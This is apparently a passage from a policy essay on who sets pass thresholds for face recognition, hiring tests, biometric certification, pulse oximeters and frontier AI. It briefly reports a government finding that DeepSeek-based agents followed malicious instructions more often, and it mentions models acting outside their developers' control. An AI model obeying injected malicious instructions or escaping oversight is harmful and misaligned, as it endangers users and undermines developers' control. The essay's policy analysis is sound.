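### Who sets the line when the tester does not

A system cannot run without a match threshold, so if neither the tester nor the law sets one, somebody else does. The buyer may leave the product on the vendor's default setting, which was at issue in Amazon's dispute with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), or choose whatever setting gives its staff a manageable number of alerts. A border agency can afford to test software on its own photographs, as Grother and his co-authors recommend, but a chain of shops may not bother, and the people it wrongly flags have no say.

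Vendors also use their rankings as a substitute for a pass threshold. The American company ROC (2025) announced that its results in NIST's tests "confirm ROC's role as a strategic provider". Paravision lists its NIST results under the heading *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind*. The 2021 agreement requires vendors to state that the results are not an endorsement, but readers can easily mistake a high rank for approval.

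A rank is weak evidence of whether a product is good enough. Iris ID's algorithm ranked 112th, but on photographs like those in the test it would probably meet both limits in NIST's own rules for checking identities. Those rules, which come from a different part of the agency, allow an algorithm to miss 1% of true matches at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. Iris ID's algorithm missed 1.08% at a false match rate a hundred times stricter, and loosening the match threshold to the permitted rate would reduce the misses. The top-ranked algorithm may still be unfit for a camera that takes much worse pictures than those in the test.

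When a test has many categories, a vendor can also usually find one in which it ranks well. In the March 2026 results, ROC's algorithm placed fourth on mugshots, fifth on border photographs and 14th on faces turned well away from the camera. ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026) says that IDEMIA claimed first place in every mugshot search and in one of the visa photograph searches, and warns that those tests involve different image conditions. Some vendors explain the limits of the results. Verihubs' *NIST Face Recognition Benchmarks* (2026) tells customers that NIST publishes no pass mark and does not certify products, and that a vendor's accuracy figure means nothing without the false match rate at which NIST measured it.

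NIST influences the market even though it sets no pass threshold, because it chooses which errors to rank. If the main table ranks software by how often it misses a true match when set to allow one false match in a million, developers have a reason to improve their software at that setting, whether or not their customers use it. The tables on demographic gaps also give developers a reason to narrow those gaps, but buyers have to look for these tables.

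### The numbers NIST sets for identity checks

NIST does set limits when it writes rules. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) cover how people prove who they are to online services, especially those of US federal agencies. NIST's Applied Cybersecurity Division leads work on the guidelines, while its Information Access Division produced the 2019 study, so separate divisions handle rule-making and measurement.

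One NIST volume covers identity proofing, in which a new user shows, for instance, that their face matches their driving licence. Another covers the rules for later logins and has different limits.

| | Identity proofing | Logging in |
|---|---|---|
| False matches | At most 1 in 10,000 | At most 1 in 10,000 in every demographic group |
| Missed matches | At most 1 in 100 | Below 5% (recommended) |
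| Gap between groups | No group more than 25% worse than the overall population | No separate limit |
| Successful spoofing attempts | Below 7% for remote checks | Below 7% (recommended) |
| False positives in searches of a database | At most 1 in 1,000 searches | Not applicable |

The previous version, from 2017, allowed 1 false match in 1,000 and recommended that no more than 10% of spoofing attempts succeed. Its performance requirements did not distinguish between identity proofing and logging in, according to Biometric Update's *More nuanced biometrics test guidance and new vouching roles*. The new login limits for false matches, false rejections and spoofing are the same as those in the FIDO Alliance's strictest level. Alignment with FIDO was one reason for the stricter false match limit, so an industry committee may strongly influence a public agency's pass threshold.

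The same product can pass the rule in one volume and fail the rule in the other. Suppose one system makes 1 false match in a million comparisons overall, but 1 in 100,000 for its worst group. It meets the login rule but fails the identity-proofing rule, because the worst group's rate is ten times the overall rate. A second system makes 1 false match in 10,000 comparisons overall and 1.2 in 10,000 for its worst group. It passes the identity-proofing rule and fails the login rule, although it exposes every group to more false matches than the first system does. The identity-proofing rule limits inequality between groups, while the login rule caps the risk to each group. NIST could not have decided by measurement which of these aims to prefer.

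NIST also requires identity-proofing providers to have their algorithms tested independently and to publish the results, at least in summary. If a provider uses face searches to look for duplicate accounts, it must conduct a manual review before rejecting an applicant. NIST leaves certification to others. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* describes how the Kantara Initiative, a private body, turned the guidelines into criteria for its own certificates.

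Once NIST proposed numbers, it faced a lot of lobbying. NIST reports that the revision took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 comments, though many weren't about biometrics. Comments came from companies that would have to meet the limits and from civil society groups, including ACLU and EPIC, which campaign on civil liberties and privacy (*Comments of ACLU & EPIC*, 2024). The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) welcomed NIST's steps on equity and asked it to go further, particularly for people applying for public benefits.

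NIST (2025) posted the comments, so outsiders can compare them with the final text. The 2024 draft on logging in required "similar" performance across demographic groups. Brian Worth of CLEAR, a company that sells identity checks, asked whether false match rates could differ between groups by a factor of 100 and still count as similar, or only by a factor of 10. He wanted NIST to define the word or turn the requirement into a recommendation. NIST dropped "similar" and applied the false match rate limit of 1 in 10,000 to every group.

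Worth raised the same problem with the draft on identity proofing. He pointed out that the international standard explained how to measure demographic gaps but not how large a gap was tolerable, and that biometrics specialists had published no agreed figure. The final version includes the 25% limit. Brian Wood (2023), who chairs a technical group on biometric security, had earlier asked NIST to require testing under the international standard for biometric performance, and it did. This does not prove that NIST acted because of either comment, since it received about 2,000 comments on the second draft alone.

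NIST did not give the companies everything they wanted. Worth objected to a requirement to test systems on people resembling their actual users, which he thought contradicted the international standard. NIST kept the requirement and added the standard. He also warned that a provider could weaken any limit on false positives by defining demographic groups broadly. NIST responded by naming sex, age and skin tone as categories to consider, but the relevant rule does not specify how finely to divide them. The Innovatrics algorithm in Grother's talk would fail the 25% rule by a wide margin if a tester treated young men born in Ghana as a group, but it would look much better if the tester combined them with enough other people.

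### Government tests of frontier AI

NIST also houses the US government's main testers of frontier AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When the UK government launched that institute in 2023, it said the institute was not a regulator and did not aim to designate any system as safe.

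In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, with the companies' agreement. They measured abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and compared the results with those of earlier models. For example, o1 solved 45% of a set of public cybersecurity challenges, and the best earlier model solved 35%. The institutes did not state what score would have been too high. They published the results for Claude about four weeks after its release and those for o1 about two weeks after its release.

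They have also been less consistent than NIST's face recognition testers about naming products. In May 2024 the UK institute published results for five models that it identified only by colour. But CAISI named the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, when it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions. CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's models before release, and it gave no pass threshold. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, did give a verdict, calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

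The institutes have a good reason to avoid verdicts, since they depend on developers for access. A company has less to fear from a tester who cannot fail its model, so it may offer earlier access and more information. The institutes can then find dangerous abilities or weak safeguards while the company still has time to respond, which is useful even if the public never sees the details.

The argument that each user should choose its own threshold is much weaker for frontier AI than for face recognition. A buyer of face recognition can read NIST's tables, reject a product and choose another. With a frontier model, one company decides whether to release it, and people who are later attacked with the model's help have no say. If the tester doesn't set a threshold, the developer does, unless a public body adopts one based on the tester's measurements, as NIST's rule-writers did for identity checks.

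## The view that a committee should negotiate the line

If testers decline to set a pass threshold and few people trust developers to set their own, the interested parties can agree on one. Engineers know what a product can achieve, buyers know how its errors harm them, and statisticians know how large a test has to be. A committee can combine this knowledge. It can also solve the competition problem that Anthropic raises, because a company that accepts a strict limit knows its rivals have accepted it too. A company that helped choose a number will also find it harder to complain later that nobody could meet it.

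A threshold that every committee member accepts may still be bad for people who were not on the committee. A committee should therefore be judged by who sat on it and what concessions they traded. The committees behind a US hiring rule, an industry certificate and a European code differ considerably in both.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* that an employer could break the law against job discrimination without intending to. The company had required a school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately and had little to do with job performance. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact. Almost any test produces some gap between groups, so regulators needed to know how large a gap should worry them.

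California's Fair Employment Practice Commission put the question to a panel of 32 professionals that year and published the panel's guidelines in October 1972. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces the earliest mention of the rule to those guidelines. Four federal agencies had been giving employers conflicting advice, and in 1978 they jointly adopted the rule in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*.

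The rule compares selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who are selected. If one group's rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. The employer then has to show that its test is valid, for instance with data linking scores to job performance. Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* gives the example of an employer that selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio is 74%, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

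Watkins and Chen found no official written justification for the four-fifths figure. They quote an anecdotal account of the panel's meeting in which the rule came from two compromises. Some members wanted a proper statistical test, but the commission's consultants, who would have to enforce the guidelines, could not carry one out. Members also disagreed about the number. Some wanted the line at 70% and others at 90%, so the panel chose 80%. No official record confirms this account.

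The choice of percentage mattered to applicants. If a firm hires 60 of its 100 male applicants and also has 100 female applicants, it needs to hire 42 women to satisfy a 70% rule, 48 to satisfy an 80% rule and 54 to satisfy a 90% rule. If the panel really did split the difference, the result depended on where each camp started. Had the lower camp asked for 60%, the midpoint would have been 75%, with no new evidence about discrimination. Both camps in the story were made up of professionals, and the story mentions nobody who spoke for rejected applicants or small employers.

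### What the ratio misses

The rule does not take sample size into account. Raghavan and Kim imagine two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 67%. The first has 100 applicants of each sex and the second has 10. If the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, its hiring would have had an adverse impact on men under the rule. Even at the first firm, a gap that wide would occur by chance about one time in ten if men and women were equally likely to be hired. Many statisticians would therefore not call it significant.

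In a large firm, the ratio can instead miss a real disparity. If an employer with 10,000 applicants of each sex hires 5,000 men and 4,200 women, the ratio is 84%, which satisfies the rule, although chance could not plausibly explain a shortfall of 800 women.

The negotiators of 1978 knew about both problems. The paragraph of the guidelines that states the rule also says that a smaller gap may still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and that a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. A crude number was enough for them because they meant it as a filter. Watkins and Chen cite a 1978 interview with Eleanor Holmes Norton, who then chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main federal agency for job discrimination. The EEOC faced an estimated 80,000 investigations a year and had to decide which to take up first. The official questions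 and answers on the guidelines called the rule "a practical means of keeping the attention of the enforcement agencies on serious discrepancies".

The four-fifths figure was meant to help officials sort cases, but it also worked as a pass threshold for employers. Validating a test was technical and expensive, as Raghavan and Kim point out, and an employer above the line could usually avoid doing it. Courts mostly resisted treating the figure as a threshold. The Supreme Court wrote in 1988 that it had been no more than a rule of thumb for the courts, and judges have found disparate impact when the ratio was above four-fifths and declined to find it when the ratio was below. They generally prefer tests of statistical significance, which were hard for enforcement officers to run in the 1970s but are now easy to run on any laptop.

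### From the guidelines into software

Computer scientists later reused the number. Watkins and Chen trace this to a definition by Feldman and colleagues, under which a set of decisions "has disparate impact" if the ratio of selection rates is 0.8 or less. Developers then built the measure into popular software for checking whether an algorithm is fair. They dropped three steps that often decide the case in law: the exceptions for small samples, the argument over which applicants to compare, and the employer's chance to show that the test was necessary.

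The timing of the test also changed. An enforcement agency computes the ratio after people have been hired or turned away, while the developer of a hiring algorithm can compute it while building the product and adjust the model until it passes. Raghavan and Kim warn that this invites gaming, and the people in a vendor's data may not resemble those who later apply to a particular employer. They also see an advantage in testing early, because a developer has information that a court will never get, and they want regulators to require several measures that use it.

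The ratio is also a poor guide outside hiring. A face recognition system might correctly not flag 99.9% of one group and 98% of another. The ratio between those rates is 0.98, well above four-fifths, yet the system wrongly flags members of the second group 20 times as often. The panel chose the four-fifths threshold for decisions in which being selected is the good outcome and a sizable share of people are selected, not for rare errors.

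### The agencies withdraw

The federal government turned against the guidelines in 2026. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion dated 9 June, concluded that they were unconstitutional. It argued that the guidelines make employers liable for unequal results regardless of intent, and so push employers to consider race to avoid liability. On its reading of the law, an employer's requirements are presumed to be job-related, and only irrational or arbitrary ones can create liability.

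The opinion specifically targeted the validation rules, which it criticised for demanding between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation depending on the type of study, and separate EEOC guidance on affirmative action. It does not rest on any claim that 80% is the wrong number, so a better-reasoned threshold would not have answered its objection. But a threshold matters only if falling below it has consequences, and the opinion would remove most of them.

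The agencies that had adopted the guidelines together began to drop them one at a time. OPM, the federal government's personnel office and successor to one of the four agencies, deleted them from its own hiring rules effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The law firm Littler reported that the office that oversees federal contractors is seeking to rescind its copy too. The EEOC planned a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) noted that the agency had not opened that rule to public comment. In October the EEOC sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* described the agency as close to scrapping the guidelines. No outcome had been reported by early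 December.

Some legal obligations remain. In June the White House's regulatory office renewed the guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026), and the EEOC needs a separate process to repeal them. More importantly, Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, so workers can still sue. The National Law Review article argues that employers would lose their "safe harbor" while keeping the liability. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reported that former agency leaders also called the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers. This is a point in favour of negotiated lines. Under the four-fifths rule, employers knew roughly when the government would leave them alone, and many may miss that.

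### FIDO's certificate

The FIDO Alliance's limits for fingerprint and face systems are firmer than the four-fifths rule. A product that exceeds them is not certified, and the vendor cannot later argue that its error rate was a business necessity.

The 2020 revision in effect traded one error for the other by raising the limit on false rejects from 3% to 5% and cutting the limit on spoofing from as much as 20% to 7%. If someone unlocks a phone with a fingerprint 40 times a day, a device that only just meets the limit would refuse them twice a day under the newer rule and a little over once a day under the older one. In return, a thief with a moulded copy of the fingerprint would get in at most 7 times in 100 instead of 20. Most people would probably accept that trade, since they can type a PIN when the phone refuses them but may lose a bank account if a thief gets in.

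Industry had a large part in negotiating the requirements. Two of the three institutions that supplied their editors, Amazon and iProov, have a commercial interest in authentication. But we can't tell from this how many vendors took part in the discussions or how they voted, and an editor may simply write down what a group has agreed.

But FIDO's members, which include banks and payment networks as well as makers of phones and sensors, do not all want the same thing. A bank that relies on a fingerprint to approve a payment may have to cover the loss when somebody fakes one, so it has a reason to want a strict limit on spoofing. A sensor maker would rather have an easy test. This conflict may protect the public more than a few seats for outsiders would, at least where a member has to cover its customers' losses.

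Nobody in the alliance has the same stake in false rejects. People with worn or damaged fingerprints get most of them, and a phone maker loses little if a small share of its customers give up and use a PIN. FIDO relaxed the false reject limit, as one would expect if the people who bear an error are absent, though the stricter spoofing checks may explain the change equally well.

Frontier AI has fewer such conflicts of interest to draw on, because most victims of a catastrophe would be neither developers nor customers. A committee of AI companies and their business customers would include nobody in the position of FIDO's banks, except perhaps insurers.

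### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has run the largest negotiation so far over safety rules for frontier AI. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models, but does not spell out how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in the detail. Signing is voluntary, and gives companies that follow the Code a straightforward way to show that they comply with the Act.

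Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The Commission's AI Office, which organised the process and can enforce the Act, had invited them. About a thousand participants commented on successive drafts, including AI companies, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. Unlike members of a typical standards committee, the companies had no vote on the text, but they could decline to sign it. Meta did, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Drafters who wanted the big developers to sign had to take that possibility into account.

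The safety chapter calls pass thresholds "systemic risk acceptance criteria". It specifies four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For these, a signatory normally has to define risk tiers by a model's capabilities. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The signatory must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound. It must also leave a safety margin for the limits of its tests and safeguards. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it may not go ahead with the model until it has reduced the risk.

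The Code sets no numerical threshold. The thousand participants and thirteen experts who negotiated it required each company to have a threshold but let each company decide where to set it. Two signatories could set their tiers for biological weapons at quite different levels of ability and both follow the Code, provided that each can justify its choice to the AI Office.

The Code still requires more than companies had promised before. Under the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies agreed to set thresholds, but the thresholds did not have to be measurable. Under the Code, a company must be able to describe the next tier up, which is close to what Mowshowitz asked of Anthropic. The safety margin also moves some of the burden of uncertainty onto the developer, as FIDO's rules do for vendors. The practical effect depends on how hard the AI Office presses companies, because a company could call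 a tier measurable and still define it with a word like "significant".

One good reason to leave the number out is that the science of these tests moves so fast that a figure agreed in July 2025 might have been useless a year later, as several of Anthropic's older tests were. A committee that includes the affected companies also finds it much easier to agree on a procedure than on a limit, because setting a limit means failing particular companies' products. It is hard to know which reason mattered more.

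### The complaint of privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, criticized the process in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), published in April before the Code was final. They complained that developers of general-purpose models were invited to dedicated workshops with the chairs, while campaign groups, publishers and smaller firms had much less opportunity to speak. In large online meetings, these participants often had to submit questions through an app and vote for the ones they wanted answered. The two groups argued that the developers had used their access to weaken the Code.

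The Commission replied that all participants had had the same opportunity to take part. It had also announced the workshops at the outset and said it would share the minutes with the other participants. The chairs presented each draft as their own independent work, revised in light of comments from all sides. The disagreement is over whether the workshops gave the developers an unfair advantage.

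The AI Act itself treats the groups differently. It lets the AI Office invite model providers and national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up" of codes, while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process". Some extra contact with developers is also hard to avoid, because only they know how they test their models and what a given duty would cost them. That justifies asking them questions, but it is a weaker reason to let them argue about how strict the duty should be when nobody else is there to respond.

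The best evidence of a shift in the companies' favour concerns discrimination. Early drafts put large-scale discrimination on the list of risks that every signatory had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks for companies to consider, and it is not among the four specified risks in the final Code. This was a definite loss for civil rights campaigners. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, though, a critic would also have to show that the companies' lobbying caused the change. The chairs might have concluded independently that discrimination was better handled by the parts of the Act that cover hiring, credit and policing.

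### Europe's standards committees

Those parts of the Act depend on another set of committees. For "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the Act sets general requirements and leaves the technical detail to European standards. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations whose joint committee on AI is called JTC 21, to write the standards.

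Corporate Europe Observatory reported in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies, and that civil society had only a small share. Formally, national standards bodies cast the votes, and these members attend as national delegates or contribute to working groups. The work takes years and is mostly unpaid, so a large company can spare someone for it more easily than a charity can. The EU funds a few organisations to represent consumers, workers and environmental interests, but they can only comment and object, not vote on the final text.

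The Californian panel of 1971 decided how large a gap between groups was too large, but even a well-balanced committee may decline to choose a number. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable. The AI Act similarly requires a high-risk system's remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", and the provider makes the first judgement. If the AI standards follow that model, an employer in Europe will be able to buy hiring software that complies with a detailed standard even though only the vendor has decided how large a gap between groups is too large.

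The committees are also late. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards available by the end of 2026. The following month the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, partly because companies could not be expected to comply without the standards. Most of the delay probably has ordinary causes, such as the difficulty of the subject and the need for consensus among dozens of national delegations. But when a law depends on a committee's standards, the companies on the committee benefit from every month of delay, whether or not any of them tries to cause it.

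## The view that public authorities should set the line

The EU Code of Practice binds only the companies that sign it, and Meta did not. A legislature can bind every company, including those unwilling to sign. It also answers to voters, many of whom would suffer from a loose threshold but have no seat on a committee or contract with a developer. Koessler and colleagues make a careful case for giving public authorities this job in frontier AI. They want regulators to define how much risk is acceptable, but they do not think anyone should yet base a decision on that threshold alone.

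### The argument from other people's risk

Koessler and her co-authors start from the fact that a company accepts some risk whenever it trains or releases a frontier model, whether or not it writes the amount down. For example, it might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that somebody obtains a biological weapon with the model's help. Most of the harm would fall on outsiders. Economists call such harms externalities, and a company that doesn't pay for them has a reason to accept too many. They conclude that regulators generally have "more legitimacy and better incentives" than companies to choose a threshold that is good for society.

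The argument could also rest on consent. Unlike patients facing an operation, members of the public cannot each consent to the release of a model, so somebody has to decide for them. An elected government has a better claim to do that than a company. However, Koessler and her co-authors mention consent only as one possible ground for accepting a risk, and it creates a difficulty for national regulators. As they point out, frontier AI companies sell their services globally, so the harm could occur anywhere. A US agency that set the limit would be accepting risks for people in Kenya or Peru who cannot vote in US elections.

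Estimates of AI risk are unreliable because there have been few incidents and nobody understands well why the models fail. The evidence is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might misuse them. And a company that must stay below a risk limit has an incentive to produce a low estimate. So for now, Koessler and her co-authors want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A regulator's risk limit could guide the choice of capability thresholds, or a company whose estimate exceeds the limit could have to notify the regulator, which might have a veto.

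Regulators in other industries have chosen such limits by looking at the risks people accept in daily life, by weighing costs and benefits, or, most often, by copying each other. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the country and industry. The case for public authorities depends on their right to choose and their reasons for choosing, not on their finding the correct number. This spread therefore does not count heavily against it, because two legitimate governments can reasonably tolerate different amounts of danger.

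The premise that estimates are unreliable still largely holds, given that Ziosi and colleagues found most developers using capability as a stand-in for risk in 2026. But *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators respond to bad estimates by requiring developers who rely on test results to publish the assumptions behind them, where that is safe, and defend them to outside experts. One assumption is that a model that fails a harmless substitute task would also fail the dangerous one, and another is that the testers drew out everything the model could do. Under this proposal, the regulator should halt development if the developer can't justify its assumptions.

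Koessler and her co-authors treat ignorance as a reason to use judgement, while Barnett and Thiergart treat it as a reason to stop. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers cannot at present justify several of the assumptions, especially those about models that act on their own and models that do not exist yet. A regulator who applied their rule strictly would therefore probably have to stop much of the work at the frontier. The disagreement is partly about who should bear the burden of uncertainty. FIDO faced the same question when it decided to judge vendors by the unfavourable end of a confidence interval.

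### Pulse oximeters

An official threshold may not protect everyone, even if the authority that set it is legitimate. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it to estimate how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. Doctors use the reading to decide who needs oxygen or a hospital bed. Testing a sample of arterial blood is more accurate, but taking the sample is slower and hurts.

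The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical oximeters for sale, published its testing guidance in 2013. It asked manufacturers to lower the oxygen levels of at least ten healthy volunteers and compare at least 200 readings with blood samples. For an ordinary finger clip, the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared difference between the device and the blood sample) had to be no more than 3 percentage points. The FDA also wanted at least two volunteers with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. The guidance was formally a recommendation, but a manufacturer that ignored it would have had to justify an alternative.

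A device can pass such a test even if it is much less accurate on dark skin. Suppose a device has a root mean square error of 2 points on eight light-skinned volunteers and 5 points on two dark-skinned ones, with equal numbers of readings from each person. The error for the whole group is 2.9 points, so the device passes. If half the volunteers had dark skin, the error would be 3.8 points and the same device would fail. Squaring the errors also counts overestimates and underestimates equally, although overestimates are often more dangerous because they can hide a patient's need for oxygen.

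Sjoding and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, looked for that error in hospital records. They took readings of 92% to 96%, which would reassure most doctors, and checked how often a blood sample taken within ten minutes showed a level below 88%. At the University of Michigan's hospital, this happened for 11.7% of the readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. In older records from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. Fawzy and colleagues (2022) found that, because of overestimates, doctors were late to recognize that some Black and Hispanic patients with Covid-19 qualified for treatment, or never recognized it.

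These studies recorded race, not skin tone, and hospital patients are sicker than the volunteers in the FDA's test. Masimo, a large manufacturer, reported no clinically significant difference between Black and white volunteers in a laboratory study of its own sensors. Some devices may well be better than others, but a buyer could not learn which ones from a test with two dark-skinned volunteers.

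Clinicians wanted warnings as well as better tests. In 2023 Roots Community Health Center, a clinic in Oakland, sued manufacturers and pharmacy chains to stop them selling the devices in California without warning buyers about the problem. The FDA issued a safety notice in 2021, held two expert meetings and published new draft guidance in January 2025. The draft calls for testing on at least 150 volunteers, with at least a quarter in each of three bands of skin tone, and limits how much a device's accuracy may differ between skin tones. The FDA had not made it final by late 2025, five years after the Michigan study, so the 2013 guidance was still in effect.

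The FDA's rule was weak even though the problem was already known. Bickler and colleagues had shown in 2005 that several oximeters read too high on dark skin at low oxygen levels, and by 2013 the FDA knew enough to mention skin colour. The 15% share of dark-skinned participants it required was close to the Black share of the US population. That may have looked fair, but a test needs enough people from a group to reveal the errors that affect it, however small the group's share of the population. The rule was still probably better than none, because the international standard allowed an error of 4 points, and without the FDA manufacturers could have sold less accurate devices to everybody.

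### What current AI laws decide

The FDA chose a number and a method. No frontier AI law in the table does the same, although one lets officials reject a developer's own threshold.

| Law | Does it set a pass threshold? | Must developers state their own? | Can officials overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No | Yes, publicly | No, but they can seek fines for breaches |
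| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | No | Yes, publicly | No, but they can seek fines for breaches |
| Illinois's SB 315, in force from January 2027 | No | Yes, publicly | No, but outside audits start in 2028 |
| EU AI Act, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | No | Yes, to the AI Office, if they follow the Code | Yes, up to withdrawing a model |

California's legislature set only part of a risk threshold in SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by its severity, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident, but it doesn't specify how probable such an incident must be before a company has to hold a model back. The developer chooses the capability thresholds for detecting the risk, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for violating its own published framework. A company that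 follows a lax framework is therefore less exposed to fines than one that falls short of a strict framework.

New York nearly went further. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The state could then have argued in court that a company's threshold was too loose. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. New York kept a faster deadline for reporting serious safety incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days, but the reports give officials no power over a model's release.

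The EU's AI Office can overrule a developer. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require access to the source code. If its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are only a few months old, so it is hard to say how readily the Commission will use them.

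European officials can therefore reject a model without first defining what would make one acceptable. That lets them respond to dangers nobody foresaw when the law was written. But a company cannot know in advance whether its model will be accepted, and the public cannot easily tell whether officials have been consistent. Mowshowitz made the same complaint when Anthropic cleared its own model.

Legislatures have been much more willing to set numerical thresholds for whom the rules cover than for what counts as passing a safety evaluation. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, while the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Koessler and her co-authors approve of using compute as a first filter, but not as a test of whether a model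 is safe.

### Amodei's proposal

Some developers now want governments to have more power over them. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the US government legal power to "block or deter" the release of any model that carries a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic had supported the state transparency laws, but argued that transparency was no longer enough because models were improving so fast.

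The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined legislation based on risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of the whole frontier. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the government would have authority to block training as well as releases. Companies would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

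Power over training matters because a model can be dangerous before any customer uses it. Thieves could steal it, or it could act outside its developer's control. A regulator who can only block releases may intervene too late to prevent either.

Amodei's main reason for wanting legislation is competition, which Anthropic also cites to justify its weaker unilateral promises. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had, on its own, delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It would also try waiting 14 days before using each frontier model for research on its successors. That is less than a quarter of even the shorter wait that Amodei wants the law to impose, which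 gives some idea of how much he thinks competition limits what a company can do alone.

Other companies have asked for something similar. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on the same day for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

Amodei's plan would change who makes the final judgement more than it would change the threshold. Anthropic's June proposal refers to a "significant" risk of catastrophe, and officials would have to decide what that means, as companies now decide what counts as "meaningful" uplift. Officials would have less to gain from a lenient reading, but they would still need a published standard for anyone to check their decisions.

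### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs that large developers can absorb but startups cannot. To use invented figures, if compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 10%. Sacks added that the plan suits a company with a single family of models, because it can spread the cost of one assessment over all its customers. A business that builds many small custom models might have to pay for a separate assessment of each.

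Public rules could exempt small companies. Anthropic's June proposal would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. That would leave out nearly all startups. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks predicted that a later draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, so part of this dispute is about where to put the cut-off.

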